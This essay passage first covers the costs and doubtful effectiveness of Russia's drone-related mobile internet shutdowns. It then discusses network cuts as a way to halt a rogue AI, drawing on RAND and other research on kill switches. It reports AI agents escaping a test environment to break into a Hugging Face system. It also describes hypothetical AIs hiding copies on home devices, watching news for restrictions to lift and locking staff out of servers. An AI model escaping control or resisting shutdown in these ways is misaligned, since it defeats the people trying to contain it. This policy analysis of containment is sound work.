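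Services on the list may still not work. The emergencies ministry's app and MAX, a state-backed messenger, are on it, but their push notifications may fail because they depend on Google infrastructure that is not, according to Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian internet lawyer cited in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026).

The shutdowns revealed that both of these apps, which officials had chosen as essential, still had a foreign dependency. Isolation would cut the same link for people on home Wi-Fi as well as those using mobile data.

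### Payments, transport, medicine and business

By June 2025 some shops could not take cards, cash machines were going offline and taxi companies were sending out cars by phone again, according to The Moscow Times' *Dozens of Russian Regions Now Face Regular Internet Outages Amid Drone Attacks* (2025). When card payments failed, people needed cash, but the nearest working cash machine could be far away. In villages near one of the Siberian air bases that Ukraine had attacked, residents had to take a bus to the nearest town to withdraw money for groceries.

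The Star's *Russia counters Ukrainian drones by turning off Russians’ mobile Internet* (2025), a New York Times story, describes a woman who lost maps, banking and the ability to pay for tolls and fuel on her phone while driving home from St Petersburg to Moscow. She had no warning and could not find out how far the outage extended. On some commuter trains, inspectors accepted only cash for a while.

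There is less evidence about the effects on medical care. A woman near the Siberian air base wrote that people had to walk through the streets looking for a signal before they could call an ambulance. Ordinary phone service in her district had failed along with mobile data, whereas voice calls still work in a typical shutdown. Complaints like hers show that the danger is real, but they don't establish how often ambulances came late.

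The shutdowns also hurt some businesses that have little to do with phone apps. A municipal heating company in Pskov said outages had kept it from finishing pipeline repairs on time, according to UAS Vision's *Russia Counters Ukrainian Drones by Turning Off Russians’ Mobile Internet*. The company may have been using the outages as an excuse, but repair crews do rely on phones for maps, drawings and ordering parts.

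### Warnings that came late or not at all

The most serious harm is that mobile shutdowns, which are meant to prevent drone attacks, can cut off the Telegram channels and apps that warn many Russians of approaching drones.

In 2025 drones struck the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, killing three people and injuring 35. Local media reported that no siren sounded beforehand, and residents could not get warnings on Telegram because mobile internet was disrupted. Na Svyazi argued that the restrictions had not diverted the drones and that the victims could have escaped if someone had warned them in time. That is plausible, but a siren could have warned them without any internet, so the shutdown only partly explains why they got no warning.

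Text messages don't need mobile data, but they are an unreliable backup for warning people about attacks. Antoniuk cites a survey by Novaya Gazeta Europe in which users in seven regions almost never received texts about attacks. In another 32 regions, the texts came for only some attacks or arrived after the strike. In September 2026, residents of Cheboksary, a city on the Volga, lost ordinary phone service as well as mobile internet. Some received no alerts, while others received dozens of copies of the same one.

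Later that month, when a large attack came during the parliamentary elections, authorities in the Moscow region had restricted mobile service but did not sound sirens or send text alerts. The Institute for the Study of War accused them of putting voter turnout ahead of safety.

Novaya Gazeta Europe also estimated that at least 36 civilians died in the summer of 2026 in strikes for which the authorities did not turn on the sirens. The estimate does not show how many of these deaths shutdowns caused, since some victims may have had working internet and others might have died even with a warning. But when the sirens are silent, people depend on their phones for warnings, which makes a shutdown during an attack more dangerous.

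### Cash, cables and landlines

People have found substitutes for much of what they lost, mostly older ones such as cash and paper maps. Many also seem to be relying more on wired internet. CNews reported that by June 2026 the average home internet bill had risen and the average mobile bill had fallen, though price changes could explain part of that. Some mobile customers have switched to cheaper plans or competing operators because they were not getting the service they paid for.

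State organisations' purchases of landline telephones tripled in the first eight months of 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landline phones* (2026). The head of Rostelecom advised Russians to keep a landline at home "like a fire extinguisher". Rostelecom has an interest in saying so because it sells landlines, but the advice makes sense. Mobile voice calls usually still work during a mobile internet shutdown, and a landline is a backup for when they don't, as in Cheboksary. A landline would probably also work if Russia disconnected its national internet, since a call between two Russian landlines shouldn't need anything abroad.

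The shutdowns remain unpopular even though people have adapted to them. The Irish Times found complaints from people who rarely criticise the state, including regional governors and pro-war reporters. Putin's approval rating in Levada polls barely changed in 2025; it was 86% in May and 85% in December. The share of Russians who thought the country was going in the right direction fell from 73% to 67% over the same months and to 55% by April 2026. Russian Election Monitor warns against blaming this decline on the internet restrictions alone, because prices and taxes were also rising and people were tired of the war.

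### Putting a price on a shutdown

Most estimates multiply four numbers: a country's economic output per day, the share of it that depends on the internet, the share of users cut off, and the number of days. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published a method of this kind in 2016. The monitoring group NetBlocks used this method and one from the African policy group CIPESA to build an online calculator, the *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, and describes its results as "rough estimates".

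As an example, suppose that Russia switched off all mobile internet for one day in 2025.

| Step | Figure used | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Output per day | World Bank figure of about $2.2 trillion for 2024, divided by 365 | $6.0 billion |
| Share that depends on the internet | 6.6% | $398 million |
| Share of that activity affected | 60% | $239 million |
| Duration | One day | $239 million |

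The 6.6% figure is based on a Boston Consulting Group forecast that the internet economy would make up 2.8% of Russian output in 2016. NetBlocks raises its figures for the large G20 economies by 10% a year to keep them current, and applying the same increase here for nine years gives 6.6%. Without it, the estimated cost would be about $100 million, so the growth assumption accounts for more than half of the estimate.

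The 60% is the midpoint of OSW's estimate that mobile networks carry 50 to 70% of Russian data traffic. Traffic is a crude measure of economic activity, because an evening of video uses far more data than a year of card payments, even though shops depend more on the payments.

Published estimates for real shutdowns vary widely. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025) put the cost to the economy by late July 2025 in the "millions". TechRadar put the cost for July alone at about 26 billion roubles, or $290 million. That is about what 1.2 days of the national shutdown in the example would cost, or around $138,000 for each of the 2,099 shutdowns that Na Svyazi recorded. The figure seems reasonable if most of these shutdowns were local and lasted a few hours.

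Top10VPN's estimate for the whole of 2025 is much higher, at $11.9 billion, or about half of one per cent of a year's output. Top10VPN used the NetBlocks calculator, so a figure attributed to both organisations is a single estimate. The total includes $3.73 billion for the throttling of Western websites, which is filtering rather than a shutdown. The remaining $8.2 billion is about three and a half times the total for eight months at TechRadar's July rate. Top10VPN also counts blocks on social media and messaging services, which may explain part of the gap.

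Radio Moldova's *The 16KB tactic* repeats two of Top10VPN's other figures, 37,166 hours of disruption and 146 million people affected. The total exceeds the 8,760 hours in a year because Top10VPN counts disruptions separately when they overlap in different regions or affect different services. Multiplying the hours by the population would therefore overstate the disruption. Top10VPN evidently didn't do this, since its estimate works out at about $320,000 an hour, compared with about $10 million an hour for the national shutdown in the example.

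Top10VPN's totals for earlier years depend heavily on its definitions. Russia's estimated loss fell from $21.59 billion in 2022 to $4.02 billion in 2023, although the big Western social networks remained blocked. It stops counting a social media block after 365 days because it assumes that users have moved elsewhere by then. That rule probably explains much of the fall.

The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator uses statistical comparisons between countries, which Internet Society (2025) presents as more rigorous than simple multiplication. The research behind it covered 92 countries and associated each extra day of shutdown with a loss of $86.58 a person. For 146 million Russians, that would be $12.6 billion a day, about twice the country's daily output. The average can't simply be applied to Russia. Governments often shut down the internet during coups and unrest, which also damage the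 economy, and a statistical model may not separate that damage from the effect of the shutdown.

### Why the figures may be wrong

Several things push estimates of this kind too high. Customers who can't order something during a shutdown may order it the next day, so the sale is delayed rather than lost. Many people can still use Wi-Fi at home and at work. A shutdown at three in the morning costs less than one at noon, but the formula counts every hour equally. People also learn to carry cash, so later shutdowns probably do less damage than the first.

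Other factors make the estimates too low. The formula may leave out losses to businesses outside the internet economy, such as the Pskov heating company or a village grocer whose card terminal stops working. It doesn't count the cost of injuries that a warning could have prevented, or of investments that companies decide not to make because they can't rely on their connection. Spending on the filtering equipment is a separate cost.

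Kreitem's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns* treats NetBlocks' figures as best-effort estimates to check later against recorded losses, and points to telecoms as an industry where losses show up directly. Russian operators' mobile traffic fell in the first half of 2026, by 40% in some regions, according to CNews. Operators expected a nationwide decline of 5 to 10% by the end of the year, according to Telecompaper's *Mobile data traffic falls in Russia after internet restrictions*.

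These figures are better evidence than any formula could be that the shutdowns changed what people did. They don't measure the cost to the economy, because some of the traffic moved to home internet connections, and the operators who sell those connections gained from it. Comparing card payments in each region on days with and without a shutdown would be more informative. The banks and the Central Bank should have that data.

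### Do the shutdowns protect anyone?

Officials argue that a drone carrying a SIM card can use mobile networks to navigate or stay in contact with its operator. In May 2025, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed that the restrictions in Moscow were a deliberate response to drone attacks. He said they would continue "as needed", according to an Associated Press story that Value the Markets republished as *Disruptions of cellphone internet links in Russia are spreading*.

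Some people with relevant experience agree. Sergei Tovkach, who runs a Russian drone company, said in The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June* that drones had stopped hitting their targets and that the authorities should have acted a year earlier. An unnamed regional official called the method fairly effective. Operation Spiderweb partly supports their view, because it depended on mobile networks near the bases.

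The argument is weaker for long-range drones. Many have several ways to navigate, including GPS, so they can keep flying without a mobile signal. In RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026), Bob Tollast, a land warfare expert at the British defence think tank, called the shutdowns "quite a desperate tactic" and noted that the government has to black out large areas for them to work at all. The Ukrainian aviation expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi also doubted that long-range drones rely on mobile internet, though his nationality gives him an obvious motive to say so. Darbinyan thinks the shutdowns prevent some attacks but points out that the total number of attacks has grown.

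The Insider and Na Svyazi compared the dates of shutdowns and drone attacks between 1 May and 18 June 2025. They found at least 200 shutdowns, of which only 78 coincided with a drone attack. In 26 of the regions with shutdowns, nobody reported any drones during that period. In a later analysis, The Insider found that about half the shutdowns coincided with a real drone threat.

A poor match between shutdowns and drone attacks doesn't prove that the authorities were lying about their reasons. They may switch off the network as a precaution when drones take off and turn out to be heading elsewhere, and Spiderweb had shown that an attack could begin thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. But in June, operators in the same region often lost service one after another over several days, which fits the official explanation badly because a drone could use whichever network was still working. The Insider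 thought this looked more like maintenance or tests of filtering equipment. Digital-rights advocates say that some regional officials order shutdowns to show the Kremlin that they are doing something.

Figures for successful strikes don't show whether the shutdowns help stop drones either. A Ukrainian open-source research group counted 23 in March 2025, 11 in April and 21 in May. Military reports suggest at least 15 in the first 18 days of June, when shutdowns had become daily. Strikes don't appear to have fallen, but Ukraine may have launched more drones in June, so a smaller share could have got through. A better test would compare the share of drones that reached their targets after flying on the same night over neighbouring regions with and without mobile internet. The Russian military could best do this, since it tracks the drones and knows when the networks were off.

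## What the Russian record says about halting AI systems by cutting networks

Russia cuts mobile internet partly because drones may depend on it. A few researchers have asked whether cutting networks could also stop an AI system that has escaped human control and is copying itself between computers. The question became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into a system at the AI platform Hugging Face. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the incident prompted more calls in Washington for AI regulation, including a bill requiring emergency "kill switches".

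### Shutting down the global internet

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. One option is to shut down the global internet so that copies of the AI can't multiply or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this.

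| Method | What it would take | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw BGP routes | Control of nearly all the largest carriers, most of them probably outside the United States | Automatic systems might reverse the change, or the AI might find routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down the root DNS servers | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Stored answers would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses |
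| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain |

Vermeer thinks the DNS might be the most feasible target, but losing it might barely affect a capable AI, because software, unlike people, doesn't need names for websites. There wouldn't be time to physically disconnect everything, but disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic.

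The paper doesn't estimate the damage in dollars, but it predicts massive economic harm because factories, banks, public safety services and armed forces all rely on the internet. Even a completely successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Its copies would still be running, and people would have to remove them without the internet.

These findings don't apply directly to what Russia has rehearsed. Vermeer left out local measures, such as splitting up a network or cutting power to a data centre, because they lack global reach, but says they are probably critical to any wider strategy.

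### Switching off the computers

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Their plans in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* mostly depend on knowing where the world's advanced AI chips are and controlling their use, and don't include cutting the internet. In an emergency, the authorities would find the hardware that a rogue AI was running on and turn it off.

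They consider shutting down an AI fairly straightforward if it is confined to data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they are not sure anyone could do it. They suggest research into extreme measures, such as turning off parts of the electrical grid, and warn that tracking down every copy might be "effectively impossible".

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives network cuts a larger role and separates accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, many AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. Governments could prepare "circuit breakers", including ways to split a national network into segments. Cutting the links may be enough in an accident because the systems are not trying to restore them.

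An AI that resists is harder to deal with. Gruetzemacher would impose increasingly severe cuts and keep each in place until someone confirmed the threat was gone, since lifting a cut too early could undo its effect. In one of the paper's examples, the AI hides pieces of itself on home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs that the restrictions are ending.

Gruetzemacher and Vermeer agree in their papers that cutting networks contains an AI without removing it, but their agreement is not fully independent because Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper. Neither paper discusses Russia's exercises.

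### Testing for continuity and testing for a stop

Suppose an AI agent has copied itself to servers in Moscow and Frankfurt, and Russia then isolates its network completely. The two copies lose contact with each other, but the Moscow copy still has electricity, chips and about 5,000 Russian networks to spread through. It also has more resources available if Russia has prepared its network well to run alone.

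Isolation could still help if it came early enough to keep the AI out, as it might with human attackers.

An exercise in stopping an AI would have to measure whether programs stopped, which the Russian exercises did not. The organisers could put harmless test programs on computers around the country, order a halt, and check that every program had stopped and stayed off after the links came back. Failures would also be harder to spot. When a taxi app stops working in Makhachkala, customers complain within minutes, but nobody complains about a hidden program that is still running. A day without complaints, which is good evidence that services continued, would therefore be no evidence that an AI had stopped.

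Russia's mobile shutdowns, which are meant to stop drones, are the measure closest in aim to halting an AI system, but no published comparison yet shows whether they work. A government that cut its networks to stop an AI might be just as unsure of the result.

The two kinds of test complement each other. If a hospital schedules its operations with an AI system, someone has to check that the hospital can manage without it before anyone orders a halt. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for requiring fallback plans, so that people can switch off a particular system quickly without seriously disrupting the work it does. Russia's search for services that depend on foreign servers is a reasonable model for finding services that depend on an AI system.

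### What carries over

Russia passed its law before its first compulsory exercise, and the law names one body, Roskomnadzor, to give the orders. Proposals elsewhere are less settled. In Britain, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. According to Giella, the US AI Kill Switch Act would authorise two cabinet secretaries and the director of national intelligence to intervene. These three officials may take longer to agree than Russia's single regulator.

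They might also disagree about what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND tabletop exercises in which analysts and current and former officials responded to a cyberattack that turned out to be the work of rogue AI agents. Until the players knew this, they couldn't settle on a response, because some options ruled each other out. For example, they might need China's help against a rogue AI, but would mobilise against China if it had launched the attack.

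Players also wanted a list of the infrastructure to unplug first but had none, much as the Russian authorities lacked a full list of cross-border lines in 2020. Barnett and colleagues recommend starting international tracking of AI hardware soon, because tracking will get harder over time.

Companies don't always obey government orders. Some Russian providers paid fines rather than connect to the national domain name system. The American bill sets much larger penalties, up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. But a fine is useless if the company can't comply. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the staff. Some of the RAND players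 suggested building physical switches into machines, which would avoid that problem.

Russia got around reluctant operators by using TSPU filters, which Roskomnadzor controls itself but which may let everything through when overloaded. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect instead if they fail or someone tampers with them. That makes sense for containing an AI, but if Russia's filters had worked that way in March 2026, the overload that apparently unblocked many sites for a night could have cut people off.

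Hidden dependencies would probably cause as much trouble in an AI emergency as they have in Russia, including for the people running the response. Sobel's amendment would require data centres to have secure channels for receiving the minister's orders, and those channels would be worth testing with the ordinary internet turned off.

Cutting networks could disrupt emergency services, whatever the reason for the cut. Russian shutdowns meant to stop drones have also stopped people from getting drone warnings. In an AI emergency, the authorities could similarly cut the networks they needed to tell the public what to do.

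### What does not carry over

Russia conducted its exercises on networks that the state could regulate. An AI that had spread abroad would be beyond the reach of any one government. Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could manage a major incident of this kind without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

The British government used a version of this argument in September 2026 when it rejected a kill switch. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying the country "cannot simply turn AI off". The reason was that the same models would probably remain available or be developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that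 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also thought a national switch would be largely ineffective unless AI providers cooperated.

This is a good objection to relying on a national switch, but a weaker objection to having one. Closing a British data centre that is running a dangerous system removes one place the system can operate from, and other governments can't easily do that for Britain.

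Russia's isolation exercises had no real opponent, since a blocked foreign server doesn't try to reconnect. The closest to one in the Russian record is Telegram, which Roskomnadzor failed to block in 2018 and took years to filter effectively. People trying to halt an AI that could copy itself might not have that much time.

Publicity is another difference. Banks had advance notice of the Dagestan test and could prepare for it, but an AI that reads the news could also prepare for an announced exercise. Secret exercises would avoid this but leave hospitals and shops unprepared and make it harder for the public to hold the organisers to account.

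### The argument for rehearsing

Advocates of rehearsal argue that an untested switch may not work when needed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that shutting a system down works if people can identify the danger in time, locate it in machines they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. According to the paper, these conditions are most likely to hold for systems with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures.

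Rehearsal may also affect whether leaders cut networks at all. Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to authorise a drastic cut if they know that society can cope with it. A country can partly measure the disruption from a cut beforehand, unlike the risk of a catastrophe, by turning things off in a small area and seeing what breaks.

The usual objection to such drills is that the effort should go elsewhere. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in 2026 that AI systems could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and called for mandatory monitoring instead. Vermeer's pessimism about global shutdowns is also a reason to focus on preventing such a crisis. Drills can also create false confidence. Russian officials have repeatedly declared exercises successful without publishing results.

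Gates's point is about timing, and a switch has to exist before anyone needs it. The worry about false confidence is more serious, but it is a reason to publish test results rather than to avoid testing. Small exercises like RAND's seem clearly worthwhile. Each took two hours and needed no preparation from the players, yet they showed that there was no list of what to unplug. Cutting off a whole country to rehearse for an AI emergency does not seem worthwhile, because it would do a lot of harm and still not show whether an AI had stopped.

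### A switch that censors can use

A state that can isolate its network in an AI emergency can also do so during a protest. Schneier and Rosson (2025), in *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, report that campaigners recorded 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. They argue that shutdowns can worsen or conceal abuses and that governments seem to be learning the practice from one another. A country that built a system for cutting off its network in AI emergencies would give others a respectable reason to build one too.

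Russian officials presented the 2019 law as a defence against foreign threats, but within two years Roskomnadzor was using equipment installed under it to slow down Twitter. An AI emergency would be an even more convenient pretext for widening control over the network, because outsiders might have no way to check whether the dangerous system existed.

Supporters of emergency powers can reply that early controls may prevent harsher ones later. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand government authority over AI, but they expect regulation to become much more invasive once dangerous systems are in use. Legal limits can also help. Sobel's amendment would require the minister to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown, and would allow a company facing enforcement action to go to the High Court. In Russia, by contrast, operators'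 claims about the filtering equipment go to a commission that Roskomnadzor appoints.

Such limits depend on courts and parliaments to enforce them, so it matters what the switch can turn off. A power to stop one AI model is of little use against protesters, although a government could use it to silence a chatbot it disliked. A power to close a whole data centre is riskier, because a newspaper's website might run in the same building. Cutting off a country's foreign traffic would be the most useful of these powers to a censor, but it would leave every AI model in the country's own data centres running.
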